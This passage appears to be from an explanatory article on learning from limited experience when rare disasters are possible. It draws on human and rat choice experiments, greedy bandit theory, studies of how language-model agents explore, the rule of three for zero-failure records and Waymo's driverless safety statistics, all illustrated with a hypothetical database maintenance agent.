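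| Sure option | Gamble | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after their own trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |

People who have read the odds tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, while people who rely on their own trials tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap, and the second tendency is known as underweighting. It makes people too willing to risk a rare loss and too reluctant to pursue a rare gain. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the gap could lead doctors and patients to disagree about vaccination. Parents can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while few doctors have seen such a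 case.

The students' samples explain much of the pattern. Of those who ran their own trials, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the choice with a possible loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble. Of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected, six took it. Students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's trials predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

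A short calculation shows why most people see too few rare events. If someone tries an option ten times, and each trial has a 0.1 probability of producing a rare outcome, the expected number of occurrences is one.

- The chance of seeing the outcome less than once is 0.9^10, or 35%.
- The chance of seeing it exactly once is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or 39%.
- The chance of seeing it more than once is the remaining 26%.

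More people will therefore underestimate the probability than overestimate it. The estimates are still right on average because those who overestimate do so by more. They see the outcome 2.3 times on average, so their average estimate is 23%. But each person, like each agent, has to act on a single sample. The maintenance agent would need 1,000 trials of the fast procedure to have roughly the same chance of seeing its 1-in-1,000 accident, and would still have a 37% chance of seeing none.

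In another experiment, described by Hertwig and Pleskac, people sampled a median of 11 trials across both options, and in 50.3% of choices they had never seen the rare event. A tenfold increase in the payoffs raised the median to 33, still far too few to reliably reveal an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

Wulff and colleagues analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The median sample was 20 trials, and in 36% of cases the sample missed at least one possible outcome. The description–experience gap was about 20 percentage points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, as the maintenance agent does. In such choices, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap was much smaller and, on one measure, nearly disappeared.

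Wulff and colleagues name reliance on small samples, and the resulting sampling error, as the largest cause of the gap. They also looked at cases in which the frequencies people had seen were within 10% of the true probabilities, so that sampling error could hardly matter. A gap in the usual direction remained in five of the six problems with enough data, so running more trials would reduce people's underweighting of rare events but not remove it.

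Part of the remainder may come from how people compare results. Hof, Zilker and Pachur (2025), in *How sampling strategies shape experience-based risky choice*, simulated two methods of comparison. In a summary comparison, the decision-maker adds up all the payoffs from each option and compares the totals. In a roundwise comparison, they compare a few results from each option at a time and pick the option that wins more rounds. The roundwise method made rare events appear underweighted, and frequent switching between the options strengthened the effect.

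A roundwise comparison counts a job that destroys data as one lost round, the same as a job that was slightly too slow. A tally of successes and failures can therefore hide a catastrophe that is in an agent's record, so operators should check what the record contains as well as how long it is.

### Rats that avoided rare extreme losses

Some animals underweight rare events as people do. Hertwig and Pleskac describe experiments in which bees foraging among artificial flowers chose as if rare rewards were less likely than they were, apparently because the bees judged each kind of flower by only a few visits. But rats can behave differently when they have much more experience.

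In one experiment, 20 rats chose among four holes about 120 times in each of 41 sessions. Most choices brought a few sugar pellets or a short time-out during which the rat could earn nothing. One hole could also impose a 240-second time-out, one could release a jackpot of 80 pellets, one could do either, and one could do neither. These extreme outcomes had a probability below 1%. The holes without the 240-second time-out had longer ordinary time-outs, so a rat that considered only common outcomes would have preferred the dangerous holes.

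Thirteen of the 20 rats largely avoided the dangerous holes and sought the jackpot only some of the time. Five chose both safe and dangerous holes without a clear bias, and the remaining two fitted neither pattern. After a 240-second time-out, most rats shifted slightly further towards safety, but a jackpot hardly changed their behaviour.

The researchers then tried to reproduce these choices with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that keeps an estimate of each option's value and moves it part of the way towards each new payoff. Even with separate weights for gains and losses, the standard version could not reproduce both the rats' strong avoidance of extreme losses and their moderate interest in jackpots. Adding a separate penalty or bonus for any hole that could produce an extreme outcome gave a much better fit, and models with such terms were the best fit for 17 of the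 20 rats. For most of the rats that avoided the dangerous holes, extreme losses acted only through the separate penalty and did not change the value estimate.

An engineer could build the same separation into an agent, so that a long run of good results would not reduce the weight it gives to an accident. But the rats had advantages that the maintenance agent lacks. Extreme outcomes came at the tenth or sixtieth choice of a session if the rat chose a hole that could produce them, so a rat that kept returning to a dangerous hole could get the long time-out many times over 41 sessions. Each time, it lost four minutes and carried on. The fitted model also takes as given which holes can produce an extreme loss. An agent that had to learn this on a live database would have to destroy data at least once before the penalty could protect anything.

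## Checking whether the agent's own choices will correct its errors

The rats that kept returning to a dangerous hole had many chances to find out what it did, but an agent that stops using an option learns nothing more about it. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lending algorithm, which observes whether its borrowers repay but never whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. The agent's estimates determine what it does next, and therefore which of those estimates it can correct.

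Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a later review chapter, illustrates the bias with restaurants. Someone who has a bad first meal at a good restaurant doesn't go back and never learns that the meal was unusual, but someone who has a good first meal at a bad restaurant returns and soon finds out that it is bad. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. Denrell and March conclude that learning is biased against risky options and new ones.

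### Why early failures weigh more than early successes

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias can arise when an agent merely tries an option less often after a poor start, without dropping it completely. In his example, an option's payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. The learner's final estimate is the average of all its payoffs. Across learners, these estimates average −0.141 and 58.7% of them are negative, even though the learners record every payoff correctly and weight them all equally.

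The cause is the size of the second sample. A first average of +1 contributes 2 to a total that the learner will divide by 12, which leaves an expected final average of 1/6. A first average of −1 contributes −2 to a total that the learner will divide by 3, which leaves −2/3. In general, if the learner makes k first trials, then h more after an above-average start or l more after a below-average one, the expected error is

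−σ√k × (h − l) / (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h))

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The error disappears if h equals l and grows in proportion to σ.

Denrell proves that the average comes out too low for any distribution of payoffs, as long as better early results always lead to more trials. Giving extra weight to recent payoffs doesn't remove the bias. If worse early results lead to more trials, the average comes out too high instead. For example, if a test team runs extra tests only on tools that did badly at first, its final averages will tend to be too high overall, because tools that got lucky at first aren't retested and their averages stay inflated.

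Ideal Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size when they update, have estimates that are right on average across all learners. But when payoffs and prior are both normal, more than half of the learners end up with estimates below the prior mean, and a minority with larger overestimates offsets them.

### When only a disaster can correct the error

When an option carries a risk of rare disaster, an agent's first error is usually to overestimate the option's value, because most small samples contain no accident. Further use will correct the estimate only by producing the accident. The hot stove effect, by contrast, suggests that agents will be too cautious.

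Suppose the maintenance agent is greedy, meaning it always exploits and never explores on purpose. It knows that the slow procedure is worth 1.0. After 20 trials of the fast procedure, it uses whichever procedure has the higher observed average. If it has one accident in n fast jobs, the fast procedure's observed average is 1.2 − L/n, which is below 1.0 whenever n is less than 5L.

When L is 50, the fast procedure is better by 0.15 per job, but an accident before job 250 makes the agent abandon it. The chance of this is 22%, or 25% counting agents that keep using the fast procedure after their first accident but abandon it after a later one. These agents never return to the fast procedure, because the slow jobs give them no new evidence about it.

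When L is 2,000, the slow procedure is better by 1.8 per job. The agent switches to it after its first accident if that happens before job 10,000, which is almost certain. On average, the first accident happens after 1,000 jobs. By then the agent has gained 200 over the slow procedure and lost 2,000 in the accident.

| | L = 50 | L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Better procedure | fast | slow |
| Likely error | an early accident makes the fast procedure look worse | a clean record makes the fast procedure look better |
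| What corrects the error | nothing, once the agent has switched | the first accident |
| Chance of using the worse procedure for good | 25% | almost 0% |
| Average cost of the error | 0.15 for each later job | 1,800 in total |

Selection also affects what an observer sees. With L = 2,000, about 37% of such agents would still be using the fast procedure after 1,000 jobs, all with clean records. A survey of only those agents would find an average payoff of 1.2. If ten companies each ran an agent that learned only from its own record, the agents would eventually have about ten accidents between them. If they shared one record, the first accident would make all of them switch.

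Deliberately retrying the rejected procedure helps when L is 50 but does harm when L is 2,000. Suppose the agent uses the rejected procedure for 1% of its jobs. If L is 50 and the agent had an accident in its first 20 trials, it needs 230 more clean trials to bring the average back to 1.0, which takes about 23,000 jobs. If L is 2,000, the retries lose an average of 0.018 per job and destroy data about once every 100,000 jobs, for as long as the agent runs. Denrell and March describe a similar trade-off, in which slower or less precise learning, or a less reliable memory, makes learners more willing to try risky and new options but also more likely to persist with bad ones.

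### Hidden treasure and hidden failure

Peshkin and Shelton (2002), in *Learning from Scarce Experience*, compared greedy and random sampling on two small bandit problems. Each problem has two actions, with average rewards of 1 and 0. In the "hidden failure" problem, the better action always returns 1, while the worse one returns 10 in 99% of cases and −990 in the rest. In the "hidden treasure" problem, the worse action always returns 0, while the better one returns −10 in 99% of cases and 1,090 in the rest. In both problems, a small sample will usually make the worse action look better.

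For each sample, Peshkin and Shelton's learner had a set probability of using the policy that looked best so far (the greedy choice), and otherwise it picked a policy at random. Every policy had to take each action at least 10% of the time, so even a completely greedy learner kept trying every action. They ran the learner 1,000 times for each setting and recorded the true value of the policy it finally chose. Greedy sampling did somewhat better than random sampling on the hidden failure and much worse on the hidden treasure.

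By a rough calculation, the difference arises because, until the rare outcome appears, a greedy learner usually takes the better-looking action 90% of the time, while a learner that picks policies at random takes each action half the time.

| Problem | Rare outcome | Chance of seeing it in 100 greedy samples | Chance in 100 random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden failure | −990 from the action that looks better | 60% | 39% |
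| Hidden treasure | +1,090 from the action that looks worse | 10% | 39% |

Greedy sampling finds an action's hidden failures sooner because it keeps choosing that action. But a greedy agent that could drop an action altogether might never find a large reward hidden in it.

Peshkin and Shelton scored only the final policy, so the learner could lose 990 along the way without lowering its score. This scoring is reasonable on a copy of the database, where a company should want the agent to use its preferred procedure as often as possible and expose any hidden failure. On the live system, the greedy agent finds the failure sooner by causing the disaster sooner. Peshkin and Shelton recommend against relying too heavily on the current best guess to guide sampling when samples are few and nothing is known about the problem beforehand.

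### When a greedy agent learns enough without exploring

The agents in these examples face the same situation every time. If the situation varies in ways that change which option looks best, a greedy agent may keep using all its options without deliberate exploration.

Suppose an agent has two tools, A and B, and databases are either small (x = +1) or large (x = −1). Tool A's average payoff is a × x and tool B's is b × x, where a and b are unknown. If the agent thinks a is greater than b, it uses A on small databases and B on large ones. If it thinks the opposite, it swaps them. Either way, it keeps using both tools. Because each tool's average payoff depends on the same unknown number for every database, the agent learns a and b even if it starts with the wrong belief.

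Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove a general version of this for two options. Each situation is a list of features, X, and an option's average payoff is a weighted sum of those features. Their main condition, covariate diversity, requires a positive number λ₀ such that, for every list of weights u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ, counting only situations where X·u ≥ 0] ≥ λ₀

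The smallest eigenvalue measures how much the situations vary in the direction where they vary least. Each option must get situations varied enough for the agent to learn how every feature affects that option's payoff, no matter how the agent's current estimates divide the situations between the two options.

Diversity guarantees that the agent picks each option with at least a fixed probability, whatever its current estimates, and that the evidence on each option keeps growing in every direction. The estimated weights therefore approach the true ones, and total regret over T rounds grows no faster than log T, the best rate any algorithm can achieve in this setting.

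The condition fails if one option can look worse in every situation. This can happen if payoffs include a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the features, such as the maintenance agent's 1.2 and 1.0. An agent that underestimates the fixed part of an option's payoff may never use that option again.

With more than two options, or without diversity, greedy agents sometimes learn well and sometimes fail permanently. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts greedy, tests whether its estimates are improving at the expected rate, and begins to explore only if they are not. They also cite a comparison by Bietti and others in which a greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. Greedy behaviour is therefore often a good default when mistakes can do only limited harm.

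Kannan and colleagues show that the variation can be small. In their model, an opponent may choose situations to mislead the agent, but random noise then shifts each one slightly. A greedy agent learns without any initial data if a single set of weights governs all the options, but it needs some trials of each option first if each has its own weights. The number of trials doesn't depend on how long the agent will run, but it rises as the noise shrinks. Without those trials, some simple problems leave the agent with a fixed chance of falling further behind the best available choices in every later round. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) reports that when the diversity conditions hold, a greedy agent almost matches the best rate that any algorithm could achieve.

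Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) show in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that, for problems with a finite number of possible payoff patterns, a greedy agent can get stuck exactly when there is a "decoy", a false account of the payoffs that is correct about one inferior option and makes that option look best. An agent that believes the decoy keeps choosing the inferior option and gets the payoffs it expects, so its experience never contradicts its mistake. Decoys exist for almost all instances of several standard bandit problems in which the situation stays the same.

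The maintenance example has a decoy when L is 50. An agent that believes the fast procedure is worth 0.9 will use the slow one and get exactly the 1.0 it expects. There is no decoy when L is 2,000, because an agent that learned the fast procedure's true average of −0.8 would know it was worse. If success means that average regret per round eventually shrinks to zero, the greedy agent can fail at L = 50 but succeeds at L = 2,000, even if it destroys a database once.

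### Why variety does not expose an accident that is rare everywhere

Varied situations help a greedy agent because they lead it to use options it would otherwise neglect, but they don't make a rare outcome more frequent. If each use of the fast procedure has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying data, whatever the database, there is an 82% chance that 200 uses on 200 different databases will destroy nothing, the same as for 200 uses on one database.

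The guarantees also require a limit on how far payoffs vary from their average. In Bastani and colleagues' result, the leading term of the regret limit grows with the square of the random variation. In the maintenance example, the accident is part of that variation, so raising L from 50 to 2,000 multiplies the term by 1,600. The guarantee remains true, but it is of little use for predicting regret over the first few thousand jobs.

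Variety is more useful if the agent can recognise what causes the accident. Suppose 1 job in 1,000 involves an old file format, and the fast procedure destroys data on every such job. If the agent records the format, a single accident may teach it to use the slow procedure for those files and the fast one for everything else. Somebody would still have to discover the problem, either in testing or by losing data. Kannan and colleagues give no guarantee for options that are rarely the best choice, and here the slow procedure is best for only 1 job in 1,000.

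### How language-model agents choose what to try

Language-model agents don't follow any of these algorithms unless a developer builds one in. Experiments with bandit problems suggest that many behave like greedy agents, and some settle on an option before the evidence warrants it.

In the delegation experiment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, agents chose between two partners that answered arithmetic questions correctly 60% and 50% of the time. After five questions each, the worse partner will be ahead 26% of the time and tied 24% of the time. An agent that commits after a few rounds will therefore often choose the wrong partner, even if it reads its results correctly. GPT-5, GPT-4 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B all committed early, although each prompt listed how often the agent had used each partner and how successful that partner had been.

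In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play a game in which they chose one of two planets to search for gold in each round. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds under each set of conditions. When both planets paid off 25% of the time, the models nearly always chose planet X first and then tended to stay there. At the least random output setting, they chose the same planet in at least 80 of the 100 rounds in 90% to 97% of games. After a failure, the models switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time. People in an earlier experiment divided their choices almost evenly.

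This rigidity didn't reduce the models' rewards in the game, because both planets were equally good. When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models usually found the better one and, at low or moderate randomness, earned about 73 or 74 rewards per game, close to the expected maximum of 75. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the habit exists, while the delegation experiment shows how it can do harm when the options are close in value and early results are misleading.

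Raising the temperature did not produce useful exploration. A higher temperature makes a model's output more random, but doesn't direct the model towards the options it knows least about. At the highest temperature, Gemini-2.5's reward in the unequal game fell from 74 to 50, partly because some of its answers were invalid. Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and found that the language models updated their estimates slowly and then chose almost deterministically.

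Training can raise an agent's average reward and make it greedier at the same time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two small Qwen models on bandit problems with five options. One method rewarded the model for making the same choice as UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest value of

observed average + C × √(log t / N)

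Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried that option, and C sets how much it explores. The second term is a bonus for options with little evidence. It keeps growing while an option goes unused, so UCB eventually tries every option again.

The table shows results for the larger model over 300 rounds in 64 test problems. The last column counts the problems in which the agent never chose the best option again after round 150.

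| Agent | Average reward | Chose the best option | Chose the option that looked best | Abandoned the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before bandit training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 of 64 |
| Model trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 3 of 64 |
| Purely greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 of 64 |

After training, the model earned more than before and slightly more than UCB, but it gave up on the best option more often than either. The difference from UCB is only three problems, which could be chance. The model's written reasoning offers a better explanation. In 98% of cases it used a formula like UCB's, but with log(N + 1) in place of log t. With C at 0.5, UCB's bonus for an option tried twice rises from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300. The bonus in the model's formula stays at 0.37 until the model retries the option, so an option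 that starts badly may never be tried again. Chen and colleagues warn that average regret can hide failures of this kind.

More information would not necessarily solve the problem. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini-1.5 Flash with 110 people over 100 rounds. They told agents after every choice what the other option would have paid, which removes the hot stove effect. One task, from Erev and Marx, offered a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble that usually pays 1 but occasionally loses 10, making it slightly worse on average. People took the gamble 71% of the time and the language models took it between 74% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received its history.

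People and models both chose as if they gave the rare loss too little weight, but they responded to it differently. The models mostly avoided the gamble right after a loss of 10, but this effect had almost disappeared one round later. A rule that picks whichever option paid more in the previous round matched 81% to 98% of the models' choices in this task, compared with 67% of people's. GPT-4o mini took the gamble most often when every prompt contained the complete record of past payoffs, so an agent can have a disaster recorded in its prompt and still choose as if it had never happened.

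Tool names can have a similar effect. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that language models explore less when the labels on their options suggest which is better. This improves results when the labels match the payoffs but severely harms results when the labels don't match. If the maintenance agent's fast procedure were called "safe_cleanup", the name might discourage the agent from trying the alternative.

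Agents also explore too little in longer tasks. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and attributed 38 at least partly to limited exploration, in which the agent settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives. In 27 runs the agent failed to use important evidence it had already gathered, and in 13 it repeated invalid actions despite clear error messages. These counts come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often the model fails.

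Prompt wording can help in simple problems. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, found that older models did better when asked to find out which option was best than when asked only to choose it. Even then, GPT-4 had trouble when the two options' success rates were only 20 percentage points apart. In the more complex tests in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, agents explicitly told to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than agents that picked partners at random. An algorithm that added a bonus for less-tested partners worked better. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports gains from running several attempts in parallel and from summarising the history at intervals.

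Stronger models have come out since these experiments, and they may explore differently. A company can check its own agent by logging the available options, the agent's choice, the relevant features of the situation and the result.

### Signs in the log that an agent has stopped learning

Several measures from these studies can be computed from ordinary logs alone, but counting how often an agent abandons the best option also requires knowing which option is best.

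- The agent hasn't used one of its options for a long time. The company can run UCB on a simulated task with similar payoffs and compare how long each option goes unused.
- The agent rarely changes its choice after a bad result. In the planet game, a switching rate of a few per cent went with near-total commitment to one option.
- The agent changes its choice right after a serious loss, then goes back to its old behaviour within two or three jobs, although nobody has fixed the cause.
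- Copies of the agent that start on the same task settle on different options and stay with them. At most one group can be right, unless the options are equally good.
- The agent's preference changes when somebody reorders the options or gives them neutral names.
- The agent uses an option only in one kind of situation. Greedy-First detects this by checking whether the smallest eigenvalue of each option's data keeps growing as jobs accumulate.
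- The agent repeats an action that has already returned an error, without changing anything first.

None of these signs proves that the agent is wrong. For example, the models that hardly ever switched in the unequal planet game earned almost as much as possible. But each sign is a reason to test the neglected option, preferably on a copy of the system, and to give the agent the result.

That test would help the maintenance agent if L were 50 and an early accident had led it to avoid the fast procedure. If L were 2,000 and the agent had used the fast procedure for 500 jobs without an accident, the slow procedure would be the neglected option in the log. Testing the slow procedure would confirm that it is worth 1.0 but would not correct the agent's overestimate of the fast one.

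## Reading a record that contains no failures

Five hundred jobs without an accident suggest that the fast procedure doesn't fail often, but they don't show that it is safe. If it destroyed data in 1 job in 100, the chance of 500 clean jobs would be 0.99^500, or 0.7%. If it did so in 1 job in 1,000, the chance would be 61%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but very weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000.

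### The rule of three

If every trial fails with the same probability p, and no trial affects another, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the smaller this chance. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which the chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

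p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples of more than 30. It addresses surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million jobs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
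| 20 | 1 in 7 | 139,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The bound is the failure rate at which a system would produce a record with no failures only one time in 20. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. If a company tests 20 agents that each fail in 1 job in 333 on average, it should expect about one of them to finish 1,000 jobs without a failure, and it will probably choose that one. If an agent has one failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

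The number of clean trials a company needs depends on L, the loss from one failure. The fast procedure gains 0.2 per job, so it remains the better choice while its failure rate is below 0.2/L. By the rule of three, it takes about 15L clean jobs to show that the rate is this low, which is 750 jobs if L is 50 and 30,000 if L is 2,000. For the worst accidents, the number is impractically large. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by counting failures would take 3 billion clean hours, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

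Adding bounds together can also give a result that is too pessimistic, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises. Suppose a job uses ten tools, and each tool has passed 1,000 separate trials. Adding the ten bounds gives a failure rate of up to 3% for the whole job. But if the ten rates added up to 3%, the chance of ten clean records would be about 1 in 10 trillion. The correct bound for the sum is 0.3%, the same as for a single tool.

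### How much depends on the prior

The rule of three uses only the trial record, while a Bayesian calculation also uses a prior. Suppose the engineers think there is a probability b that the fast procedure fails once in 1,000 jobs, and that otherwise it never fails. After n clean trials, their belief in the flaw should be

b × 0.999^n / (b × 0.999^n + 1 − b)

If their belief starts at 10%, it falls only to 9.8% (0.098/0.998) after 20 clean trials. Reducing it to 1% takes about 2,400 clean trials.

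| Belief before the trials | After 20 clean trials | After 1,000 | After 3,000 | Clean trials needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 4,600 |
| 10% | 9.8% | 3.9% | 0.5% | 2,400 |
| 1% | 0.98% | 0.37% | 0.05% | none |

The table also depends on the assumption that the flaw, if it exists, causes an accident once in 1,000 jobs. If it caused one in 100,000, then 3,000 clean trials would lower the probability that the flaw exists only from 10% to 9.7%.

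Engineers who don't want to commit to one failure rate can spread their belief over all possible rates, commonly with a beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, act like counts of earlier failures and successes. After n clean trials, the chance that the next trial fails is a/(a + b + n). Two standard choices meant to express ignorance are a = b = 1, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, and a = b = 0.5. With L = 2,000, the company should switch to the fast procedure once the chance of failure on the next job is below 1 in 10,000. That takes about 10,000 clean trials with the first choice and about 5,000 with the second.

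Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that uninformative priors are unsuitable when nobody has seen a failure. These priors give a 50% chance that the system fails more than half the time, which hardly anyone would believe of a system they were considering using. In the paper's example, 167 patients receive a new X-ray contrast agent and none has a serious reaction. The older agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, 12 times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead start from an expected risk equal to the old agent's, with a 95% chance that the true risk is less than five times that. After the 167 patients, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, and the chance that the next patient reacts is 0.022%.

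They also show that using a cautious upper bound for the false-positive rate can make a real danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate is at the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000, she had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. A prior based on medical experts' advice put the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000 and her chance of having the disorder at 5.3%. An operator could make the same mistake with a monitor that has never raised a false alarm, by assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate and then dismissing the first warning.

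In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a reliability researcher writes that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on prior confidence. The post adds that nobody would develop a driverless vehicle without first taking many precautions, so it is unrealistic to start from complete ignorance.

Those precautions give an operator something to base a prior on. The engineers who built the maintenance agent should supply the evidence, because they know its permissions, its backups and how similar tools have failed. But the prior should be chosen by someone who would answer for lost data and gains nothing from an early release. That person should write it down before the first trial, because after 1,000 clean jobs people can easily believe they were never very worried. If reasonable people disagree about the prior, the company can repeat the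 calculation with each of their numbers, and if the decision changes, the trials have not settled it.

### What 271 million driverless miles establish

Driving is the largest public example of this problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That distance is 3 divided by the US death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

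Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which the fleet would be involved in about 96 deaths. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would show that the fleet's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

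Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now covered almost the distance in the first calculation. Its published safety analysis includes 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The record includes injury crashes, which makes it more informative about injuries than a record with none. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, the cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance. The cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

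An independent study supports the finding on injuries. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Even if none of the three or so serious crashes was fatal, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, just above the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If all three were fatal, the bound would be about 2.9. The national rate is also an imperfect standard for Waymo, because it covers every kind of road and vehicle and counts deaths instead of crashes. Waymo's cars are probably also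 involved in fewer deaths, but that is an inference from the large reduction in serious crashes.

Three of Waymo's five areas had no serious crashes. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly among them.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
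|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is convincing. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had a 15% chance of matching it.

### Trials that repeat each other

The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes. An agent's jobs often don't meet these conditions. Suppose the maintenance agent has done 1,000 clean jobs, 100 on each of ten databases, and that the fast procedure destroys data only on databases with a certain old file format. Repeated jobs on the same database add no information about whether it has that format, so the company has effectively run ten trials. The upper bound on the share of databases with the problem is therefore 26%, not 0.3%.

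An operator can check for this by counting the distinct databases, customers or kinds of task in the record and using that number as n. It also helps to see whether ordinary errors cluster. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and score an agent's consistency on it as

(2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an agent fails at some tasks but its scores are close to 1, success depends mainly on the task, and repeating a task gives little new information. Rare disasters may not follow the same pattern as ordinary errors, but an operator who has never seen one has little other evidence.

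### Conditions that change after the test

A record describes the system that produced it and the conditions it operated in. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities without much snow, so it gives no direct evidence about freeways or winter roads. The analysis also pools successive versions of the software. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles up to the end of March, so nearly a fifth of the June total came from the last three months. In August, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method counts such crashes regardless of fault, but this one happened after the cut-off date and outside the five areas.

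For software agents, the change can be as small as a new model version or a renamed field. A company should log the version and conditions of every trial, and count only the trials that match present use. If the maintenance agent did 3,000 clean jobs before an update and 200 after it, the strict upper bound is 1.5%, not 0.1%. The older jobs can still inform the prior if someone can explain why the update should not matter.

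Deliberately changing the test environment helps show how much of an agent's old record still applies. Rabanser and colleagues reorder data fields, change date formats and rename parameters, then divide the agent's success rate under the new conditions by its original rate. In separate tests, they make tools time out or return errors. A sharp fall in success is a good reason to discount earlier trials. If success does not fall, the agent copes with the changes in ordinary work, but a test of a few hundred jobs would probably still miss a new 1-in-1,000 failure.

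### Failures nobody notices

A record without observed failures can contain unobserved ones. If monitoring catches only a share d of failures, n apparently clean trials give an upper bound of

3/(n × d)

With 1,000 trials and monitoring that catches one failure in ten, the bound is 3%, ten times higher than it seems.

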